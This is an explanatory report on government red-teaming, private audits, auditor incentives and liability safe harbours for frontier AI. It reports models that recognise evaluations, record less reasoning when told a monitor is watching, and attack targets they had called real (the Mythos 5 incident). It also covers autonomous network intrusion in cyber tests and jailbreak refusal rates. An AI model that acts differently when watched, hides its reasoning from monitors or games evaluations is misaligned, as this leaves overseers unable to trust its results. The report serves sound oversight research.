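Some tests depend on secrets that a company doesn't have. For example, a private tester may not know which details would help someone build a nuclear weapon, and officials who know can't simply share them. Anthropic therefore began working in April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons.

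NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs, in a form they could share with Anthropic's staff, that distinguish questions about weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. Because Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, it generated prompts to test the classifier instead of using real conversations. There were more than 300 of these prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic refined the classifier.

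Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Those rates imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful, so a set of 300 would include only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless prompts could still flag none in a sample of 80. In real use, where conversations about nuclear weapons are rare, the classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East. A further check, based on several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

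The partnership gave Anthropic both a test result and a working safeguard, and much of their value came from the NNSA's knowledge. Anthropic said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

A government tester can also compare rival companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic have good reasons not to give each other their unreleased models, but both can give them to UK AISI. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good at cyberattacks as Claude Mythos Preview (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). Without a shared test, each company could choose the measure that suited it. CAISI and UK AISI have also compared American models with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST calls those results preliminary because they rest on a small set of benchmarks.

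Finally, taxpayers fund CAISI and UK AISI, so neither risks losing a developer's fee after a harsh report. But a developer that dislikes the findings can decline to share its next model.

### The December 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

UK AISI's toughest hacking test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier and much weaker network, The Last Ones. UK AISI estimates that a human would take about 20 hours to complete that network's 32 steps, and reports that Mythos Preview finished them in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

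The earlier networks contained a weakness that the designers had planted for models to find. Zero Energy had no planted weakness and followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model could find and exploit a path of attack by itself. The testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

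| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These figures come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a true success rate of at least about 78% on this network. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

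Two conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The network had no security team to notice the intruder and lock it out, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) still concludes that the models could compromise a more secure network without human help. The test doesn't show how often they would succeed against an alert security team, or from the intended starting point.

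The result was directly relevant to OpenAI's own risk rating. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model's cyber abilities are "Critical" if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that its preliminary tests could not rule out this level, and it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" when that model launched in November.

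UK AISI said its results supported the "Critical" rating for both models. Zero Energy is evidence mainly for the second description, because a single simulated network can't show what a model would do to many real systems. Even so, an outside body agreed with OpenAI's own unwelcome assessment, so the company had apparently not understated the danger.

The rating measures what the models can do without safeguards, so it doesn't show whether the safeguards are good enough for a public release. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but some requests still got through. Safeguards on OpenAI's service also would not apply to someone who stole the model's weights.

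### What a clean result leaves open

Testers who find nothing alarming may have failed to draw out a model's abilities. UK AISI tries different prompts, extra training and added software tools, but says it is still far from being able to claim that its tests show the most a determined user could achieve. CAISI's team at first thought the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers, and if it had stopped there, OpenAI would have received a much more reassuring report. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy also doesn't show that the model is harmless, since most hospitals have weaker networks.

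The model may also change. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, chance could explain that difference, but the later version also beat a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved. UK AISI suggests testing again after a major update, a new tool such as web search, or an outside discovery that lets users get more from the same model.

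A third problem is that a model may recognise the test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that AI systems were losing several of the properties that make oversight possible. In one AISI test, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), says that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

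The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 concluded it was in a test that often, or that it behaved differently as a result. Anthropic tried to measure the effect on behaviour and reported the results in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. It examined the model's internal workings during its own behavioural audits and, in 43% of transcripts, found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The share was 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5.

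But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, evaluation awareness changed its models' behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount a good result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists two related limitations: models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

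If a model detects that it is being tested, the results can mislead in either direction. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is. A model that treats the scenario as harmless to real people may behave worse than it would in ordinary use, and a developer could be tempted to dismiss a bad result for that reason.

The July incident is a warning against doing so. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning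 suggests that it thinks the situation is simulated.

Larkfield could help its testers by giving the model the same task in settings that look more and less like a test, and reporting any difference in its behaviour. That would not catch a model that recognises both settings as tests, so Larkfield should also monitor the model's behaviour after release.

### What the developer may say afterwards

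UK AISI says its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety, and it does not guarantee that its feedback to developers is accurate. It also thinks the science is not yet mature enough for an outside test to certify a system as safe. After working on OpenAI's biological safeguards, the institute judged that they had become substantially stronger and that getting past all of them now took sophisticated techniques. That judgment covers only one kind of misuse, and the institute did not say that the remaining risk was acceptable.

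A developer can fairly describe what happened in a government test. Suppose UK AISI tests the January version of Larkfield's model for two weeks. The model takes over six of ten practice networks with its safeguards off, and the testers find two ways past the safeguards when they are on. Larkfield fixes both weaknesses, but the testers have time to confirm only one fix. Larkfield may say all of this, as long as it names the version tested and adds that it has since given the model a new tool that nobody outside the company has tested.

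Larkfield should not say that the model "passed", because nobody set a pass mark, or that the government approved the release. Advertising the repaired safeguards without mentioning the six networks would also mislead customers and turn the test into regulatory cover. Before publishing its statement, Larkfield should ask the testers to check it against their report.

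## Hiring outside red teams and auditors

Government testers choose which models to examine, and they mostly examine the models rather than the companies that build them. A developer that wants more outside scrutiny has to hire a private red team to look for failures or a private auditor to check the company's claims against a standard.

Red teams borrow many of their methods from penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to break into its own network. Brundage and colleagues explain that these testers combine small weaknesses that a checklist would miss, then help the company fix them, often over several rounds. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, asks a red team to make the public version attack a hospital. If the team succeeds, Larkfield knows its safeguards are too weak, but it learns less from a failed attempt, because a foreign state may have much more time and skill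 than the red team.

An auditor would start from a claim Larkfield has made, for example that it never releases a model until its safety committee has seen the red team's results. The auditor would then read the committee's records and interview its members to find out whether they saw the results before the last release. An auditor may hire a red team to gather evidence, but a red team's report alone doesn't show what the company did with the findings.

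An audit can be only as demanding as the standard it applies. Current laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy but specify little of its content, so auditors can often check a company only against its own promises. If Larkfield's policy rules out only models that can design biological weapons, Larkfield could pass its audit and release a model that can shut down hospitals. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply regulations and industry best practice as well, but they concede that there are no agreed detailed criteria yet.

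### How an accurate audit can mislead

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

An auditor might examine Larkfield's public model while its engineers use an internal version with wider permissions. Or Larkfield might loosen a filter a week after the audit, and customers would then be using a different system from the one the auditor tested. Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. A model that refuses to plan an attack in one conversation may still help a criminal who splits the job into innocent-looking requests across several accounts. Larkfield might also guard its public service well but keep the model's weights on a poorly secured server, where a thief could steal them and run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor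 praised.

These errors are why Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including its computing hardware. Computing time that Larkfield can't account for may point to a training run it didn't disclose.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Few companies can afford to have outsiders examine everything, so readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. The last column of the table gives their forecasts from January 2026.

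| Level | Length | Access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice | Already in use |
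| AAL-2, moderate | Months | A partial view of the model's internal workings; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; staff in several departments | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, relevant staff and safety decisions | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers | Early 2027 at best |
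| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Late 2027 at best |

The biggest difference is between the second and third levels. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the company may be mistaken or careless but isn't lying. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that customers are getting the model that was tested. Neither is likely to discover a second model that the company has hidden.

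AAL-3 auditors would look for concealment, while AAL-4 is for readers of the audit who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to verifying arms control treaties and think the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. AAL-4 would involve checking the chips themselves, including destroying some samples to look for tampering.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. The readiness date for AAL-2 depends on agreed methods and better protection for trade secrets, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume large investments that would have to start soon.

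Most outside testing in January 2026 fell short even of AAL-1. Evaluators usually had the same access as ordinary customers, and their testing rarely lasted more than a few weeks. Some faced strict limits on how many questions they could ask, or found that the developer had updated the model halfway through testing. In one of the first AAL-1 audits, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR read an unredacted version, so it could tell the public whether Anthropic's redactions were reasonable.

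### From contract to published summary

Suppose Larkfield hires a firm for an AAL-2 audit. Under the process that Brundage and colleagues recommend, the two sides first sign a contract setting out the audit's scope, what the auditor may see and what each side may publish. The fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor chooses the methods and can widen the inquiry if something unexpected turns up. Developers and evaluators have usually negotiated such terms privately, case by case. The AI Evaluator Forum, which several evaluation groups founded in December 2025, has published a baseline standard, AEF-1, that developers and evaluators could copy into other contracts.

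Before testing starts, the auditor writes down the questions, the measures and what will count as success. This stops either side from changing the pass mark after seeing the results. Larkfield then provides access, perhaps on its own premises or through monitored laptops. Larkfield should not be able to watch the tests, and it promises not to keep the questions or train its models on them. If it withholds records without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what is in them, as financial auditors do.

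Next the auditor runs the tests, reads internal records and interviews staff in several departments. Interviews can reveal problems that an auditor would miss by reading only the written policy. Larkfield's policy, for example, may allow the safety team to stop a release, while the team's members say that nobody has ever dared to try.

Larkfield sees a draft of the auditors' report and can correct factual errors or add evidence. This step is necessary because auditors make mistakes, but it also gives the company its best chance to soften the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose limiting the company's input to set points in the process, recording its objections and sending serious disputes to arbitration.

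In the final report, the auditor states what it examined and what it left out, the assurance level, its conclusions and the reasons for them, and what Larkfield should fix. Larkfield's board and senior executives receive the full report, and sometimes regulators do too. The public gets a summary and a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

The report should also list the conditions under which it stays valid, such as the version of the model and the settings of its safeguards. If Larkfield makes a major change, the auditor's approval lapses until someone has reviewed the change. The AI industry has not agreed on what counts as a major change, so the contract should define the term.

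### What governments require or ask for

| Scheme | Who it covers | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | An outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary; auditors due by December 31, 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An independent audit every year | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
| Great American AI Act | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | A licensed auditor | Discussion draft |
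| FRONTIER Act | Large and very large developers, by revenue and AI spending | A yearly audit for both; a licensed assessor for the very large | Bill |

The White House accord has the earliest deadlines. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three layers.

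Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with officials on December 3. Each company will form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and will have minimum standards for its controls by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by January 31.

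The companies have therefore promised to hire auditors a month before the standards for the controls being audited are due. The companies will also write those standards themselves. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. Because the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", a company could probably meet the December deadline by hiring a red team for three weeks.

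Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, calls the accord's approach to independent assessment a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the AI auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Schellman would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms like itself, but that doesn't invalidate her question.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin a year later. The delay gives audit firms time to hire and train people, but developers will release many models before the first audit report.

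Two federal proposals would also license the auditors, which they call independent verification organisations. The earlier, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), dates from June. According to the official *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, CAISI would issue the licences and could revoke them from firms that lost their independence or used obsolete methods. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times its reported budget in 2026.

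The later proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), would require a yearly audit of whether a developer followed its own safety framework if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework is good enough, so it could no longer satisfy its auditors just by following a weak framework.

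The bill would give these licensed assessors a very hard job. It defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a private firm would have to weigh, for example, faster drug research against the chance of a mass attack on hospitals. Audit firms have little experience with such judgments, and two honest firms could easily disagree.

The bill's reporting rules are stricter than the accord's. The assessor would report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the assessor would then have seven days to judge whether that is enough. An assessor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend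 the model. The bill also covers models that a developer uses only internally.

### The liability shield for auditors

Auditors can be sued too. Brundage and colleagues worry that an audit firm, which is much smaller than its clients, might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems because one lawsuit could ruin it. To address this, both federal proposals would protect licensed organisations from liability.

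The June summary describes licensed organisations as immune from claims for losses caused by an AI model they have audited. The FRONTIER Act sets out a similar immunity for losses from a catastrophic risk, which it defines by much the same thresholds as Anthropic's draft bill, including $1 billion in damage. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the assessor's wilful misconduct, and the victim must prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases.

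Suppose a licensed assessor carelessly skips the cyber tests on Larkfield's model, and a criminal then uses the model to shut down a hundred hospitals, causing $2 billion in damage. The hospitals can't recover anything from the assessor. The family of a patient who died can sue the assessor only if they can show that it did something much worse than carelessness. The shield covers only the assessor, so the victims can still try to sue Larkfield.

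This protection seems too broad because, under the bill, it depends only on the auditor holding a licence at the time of the assessment. Brundage and colleagues want any shield to depend on the auditor following best practices. The Commerce Department could revoke a careless auditor's licence later, but that wouldn't compensate anyone. The protection also seems too narrow, because it wouldn't apply if Larkfield sued an auditor over a harsh report that drove away customers. An auditor may fear that lawsuit more than one over a catastrophe, because any honest report could lead to it.

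### The problem of who pays

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would still choose and pay its own auditor. For compliance audits, the bill bars the developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the results. The auditor would still face the main temptation, which is to please a client who can hire someone else next year.

Hiring outside auditors has gone wrong in finance. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting for it. Congress later restricted such consulting and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues report that the board's inspectors still find auditors who complete checklists but miss bigger problems.

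The small number of AI clients makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House accord, and charged them equally, would get about 17% of its income from each, so it would need other clients to get below either limit. Auditors may also hold shares in the companies they audit or hope to work for them. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to own no direct stake in a company they audit, and want waiting periods for people who move between auditing firms and AI companies.

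### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing how auditors are paid comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The state already required many polluting plants to have a private audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

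The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then visited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings closely matched the engineers'.

Under the old rules, the audits were nearly useless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust from chimneys), while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time and were more honest under the new rules, so incentives, not just character,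 must explain much of the difference.

The new rules also gave plants a reason to pollute less, since they could no longer buy a clean report. Pollution at these plants was lower by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for extreme violators.

### What carries over to AI

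The experiment provides strong evidence that paying auditors differently can make them more honest. But the researchers changed several things at once, so it's hard to know how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. A government that copied only central payment might get a much smaller effect.

Gujarat's auditors also had an easier task. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and check the reading against a legal limit, but there is no such test for whether Larkfield's safety team can really stop a release, so two honest auditors could disagree about it. Repeat checks would work best for the parts of an AI audit that resemble a measurement, such as how often a model breaks into a practice network or whether the safety committee met before a release.

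Random assignment of auditors works less well when there are few firms. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety testing of frontier AI, with perhaps 15 to 50 each at METR and Apollo Research. Some groups specialise, so a random draw could send experts on biological weapons to examine a hacking model. If there are only four qualified firms, each knows it will probably be assigned the same developer again within a few years. An individual auditor who hopes to work at Larkfield one day also has a reason to be lenient, regardless of who pays for the audit.

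The largest difference is that Gujarat's regulator could close a plant after an honest report, whereas the White House accord gives officials no power to act on an auditor's findings. Better incentives might make reports under the accord more accurate, but a developer could still ignore them. The FRONTIER Act is closer to Gujarat's system because the government would receive the reports and could suspend a model in an emergency.

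### Comparing the remedies

With pooled fees, developers pay a levy into a fund that pays the auditors, so a developer can't reward a friendly auditor with more money. But pooling doesn't achieve much alone if the developer still chooses the auditor, because it can choose a lenient one. The cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. For a developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years, a $1 million audit would be about 0.03% of average annual spending.

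If a third party assigned auditors, developers couldn't choose lenient ones. An agency or industry body could keep a list of qualified firms and choose at random among those with the right expertise for each developer. It should let a developer object to an auditor with a real conflict of interest, but not to one with a reputation for being strict. Random selection would work only with enough qualified firms to choose from. Until then, the agency or industry body could at least rotate auditors so that no firm examines the same developer for many years in a row.

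Oversight of auditors is probably the best place to start, because it works even with a handful of firms. A public body could pick one audit a year, send in a second team with the same access and compare the results, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier one. The department could also revoke an assessor's licence if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, unless the assessor had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives assessors a good reason to put warnings in writing. But without repeat checks, a lax assessor might keep its licence for years, because disasters are rare.

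Insurers could also pay the auditor. An insurer that covers Larkfield loses money if the auditor misses a danger, so it has reason to want an accurate report. But it cares only about losses it has to cover, and many of the worst may be too large for anyone to insure. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model, because there's little evidence about any of them besides the Gujarat study.

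A sensible arrangement would combine a levy to pay for audits, an agency to assign the auditors, and repeat checks on a sample. Larkfield can adopt part of this without waiting for a law. It could sign a three-year contract that it can't cancel over a bad report, publish the fee, and let an outside body choose the auditor.

### Legal protection for testers

Auditors under contract have permission to attack the model, but independent researchers often don't. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) pointed out that AI companies' terms of service prohibit much of what a tester needs to do, such as trying to get past safeguards. A company can suspend a researcher's account or threaten to sue, which may deter people from looking for problems or publishing them.

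Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the rules for reporting flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. To stop companies from favouring friendly researchers, an independent body such as a university could decide who qualifies, and researchers could appeal if they lost their accounts.

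Liability protection for outside researchers matters even when a developer has hired a red team. Larkfield's hired testers have special accounts, so they can't easily find out whether Larkfield's staff would notice a criminal using an ordinary account. A researcher can test this by opening several ordinary accounts and spreading an attack across them, but will probably break the terms of service.

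American law only partly protects outside testers. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It is also unclear whether "security research" includes getting a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to give AI testers an exemption from the rules against bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought their difficulty came from the companies' terms of service rather than from those rules.

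Companies can fill much of this gap themselves. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers publish what testers may do, provide a channel for reporting flaws and promise not to retaliate against those who use it. The protection should have conditions. Larkfield can reasonably require researchers to report a dangerous flaw privately before making it public, and not to steal customers' data. But it shouldn't require them to get its permission to publish, because it could then suppress any embarrassing finding.

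A company can give up its own right to sue testers, but it can't exempt them from criminal law. This matters most for sexual images of children, which are illegal to create or possess in Britain, even to test a model. Developers there have therefore had to judge their safeguards without directly testing whether their models would produce such images.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether a model can generate child sexual abuse material. The proposal also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It protects only approved testers, while Longpre and colleagues wanted to protect everyone who acts in good faith. The narrower protection is reasonable here, because a general good-faith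 defence would give offenders an excuse.

The amendment lets ministers set up the scheme through regulations, so passing the bill doesn't protect anyone immediately. Before entering the first prompt, a tester needs to confirm that the regulations are in force and that its authorisation covers the planned work.

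## Writing the terms of a liability safe harbour

A developer can take official advice, submit its model for testing, hire an auditor and still lose a lawsuit. A legislature can change that by enacting a safe harbour, but its wording may decide whether the victims of an accident receive a billion dollars or nothing.

Suppose a criminal uses Larkfield's model to shut down the computers of several hospitals, and 120 patients die. The criminal directs the attack from start to finish. Larkfield had published a safety plan and followed it, but the company was careless because it did not repeat its tests after a routine post-release update, as a careful developer would have. The update had weakened one of the model's safeguards. Nobody at Larkfield knew this, so the company was not reckless, meaning that it did not consciously ignore a serious risk. A court would award each victim's family $10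 million, or $1.2 billion in total, and the criminal has no money.

Without a safe harbour, the families could sue Larkfield for negligence. They would have to prove that a careful developer would have repeated the tests and that repeating them would have prevented the deaths. If they succeeded, Larkfield and its insurers would pay damages.

### The choices a drafter faces

A drafter has to decide what a developer must do to qualify for protection. Publishing documents takes little effort. Passing an audit takes more, and the developer might fail. An agreement with a government agency could require a lot of the developer or almost nothing, depending on whether the developer has to act on what the agency finds.

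The protection can also vary in strength. In the weakest form, compliance is one piece of evidence that the developer took care, and a jury can give it little weight. Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the developer took care unless the victims produce evidence that it didn't. A damages cap limits what victims receive if they win. Under immunity, victims receive nothing from the developer even if they can prove carelessness.

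The terms also determine which claims the protection covers. It might apply to misuse by criminals, to the model's own mistakes or to both. It might block only action by regulators, as in the EU's sandbox, which protects firms from fines but not damages. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, a bill from September 2025, would let developers apply for temporary waivers of federal regulations, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). Such a waiver would not by itself stop the Larkfield families from suing.

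Most safe harbours have exceptions for bad conduct, and the drafter must decide how bad the conduct has to be. If only recklessness forfeits the protection, Larkfield keeps it. Someone should also check that the developer has met the conditions. The protection needs an end date or a way to revoke it, because otherwise a certificate for one model might protect a very different one years later.

American legislators and scholars have combined these terms very differently. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, a federal bill, in 2025. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed a system of licensed private regulators, and California's SB 813 began as a similar scheme. Illinois considered a broad shield, SB 3444, and Texas enacted a narrow defence. Two older federal laws cover other dangers: the SAFETY Act of 2002 for anti-terrorism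 products and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 for nuclear accidents.

| Text | What earns protection | Strength | What forfeits it | Who checks | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Publishing documents about the model and its limits | Immunity for errors in professional use | Recklessness or wilful misconduct; out-of-date documents that cause harm | Nobody before a lawsuit | No end date |
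| Ball's proposal | A certificate from a licensed private body | Immunity for misuse by others | Gross negligence, recklessness or deceit | The private body, every year | When the developer loses its certificate or the body loses its licence |
| SB 813, March 2025 | A certificate from a private body | Complete defence | Intentional misconduct | The private body | When the certificate ends |
| SB 813, as signed | An audit against a recognised standard | Evidence only | Nothing | An auditor | No end date |
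| SB 3444 | Publishing a safety protocol and a report, or signing a qualifying agreement | Immunity for "critical harms" | Intent or recklessness | Nobody before a lawsuit | When overlapping federal rules arrive |
| Texas HB 149 | Finding a violation through testing, feedback or review | Complete defence against the state | Nothing specified | The attorney general or a court | No end date |
| SAFETY Act | Approval by the Department of Homeland Security | Damages cap; near-immunity with a further certificate | Fraud or wilful misconduct in the application, for the near-immunity | The department | After five to eight years |
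| Price-Anderson Act | A nuclear licence and insurance | Damages cap | Nothing | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Congress has renewed it until the end of 2065 |

### The RISE Act's protection for professional tools

The U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), the RISE Act, would protect a developer only when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, uses its product to serve a client. The criminal who attacked the hospitals was not doing that, so the bill would not affect the families' ability to sue Larkfield.

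The result would be different if a doctor used Larkfield's model to calculate a dose and the model got it wrong. Larkfield would be immune if it had published the model's specification, clear warnings about known failures, and a model card, which describes the model's training, tests and limits. The patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice. Larkfield's immunity is reasonable if the doctor could have checked the dose in a reference book, but less so if nobody outside Larkfield could have spotted the error.

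The RISE Act has two terms worth copying. A developer may redact trade secrets from the specification only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new way the product can fail. If it misses that deadline and the delay causes an injury, it loses its immunity for that injury.

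### SB 3444 and the 100-victim threshold

The Illinois bill would have covered much larger disasters. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444, defines a "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would not be liable for such a harm if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

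The 120 deaths at the hospitals meet the threshold, but the bill also requires the harm to happen in one of two ways. Either someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model itself, with "no meaningful human intervention", does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The criminal directed the hospital attack, so the shield would probably not apply and the families could sue.

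If the criminal had instead used the model to make a nerve agent that killed the same 120 people, the families would have no claim against Larkfield. If the criminal had typed a single instruction and left an AI agent to attack the hospitals overnight, the lawyers would have to argue over whether that instruction counted as meaningful human intervention.

Another flaw in the threshold is that it protects developers only when the harm is large. If a nerve agent killed 99 people, injured nobody else and did little property damage, the victims' families could sue Larkfield for negligence. If it killed one more person, Larkfield would be immune. A legislature might have a reason to limit ruinous claims, but this bill would remove the developer's whole liability for the worst disasters.

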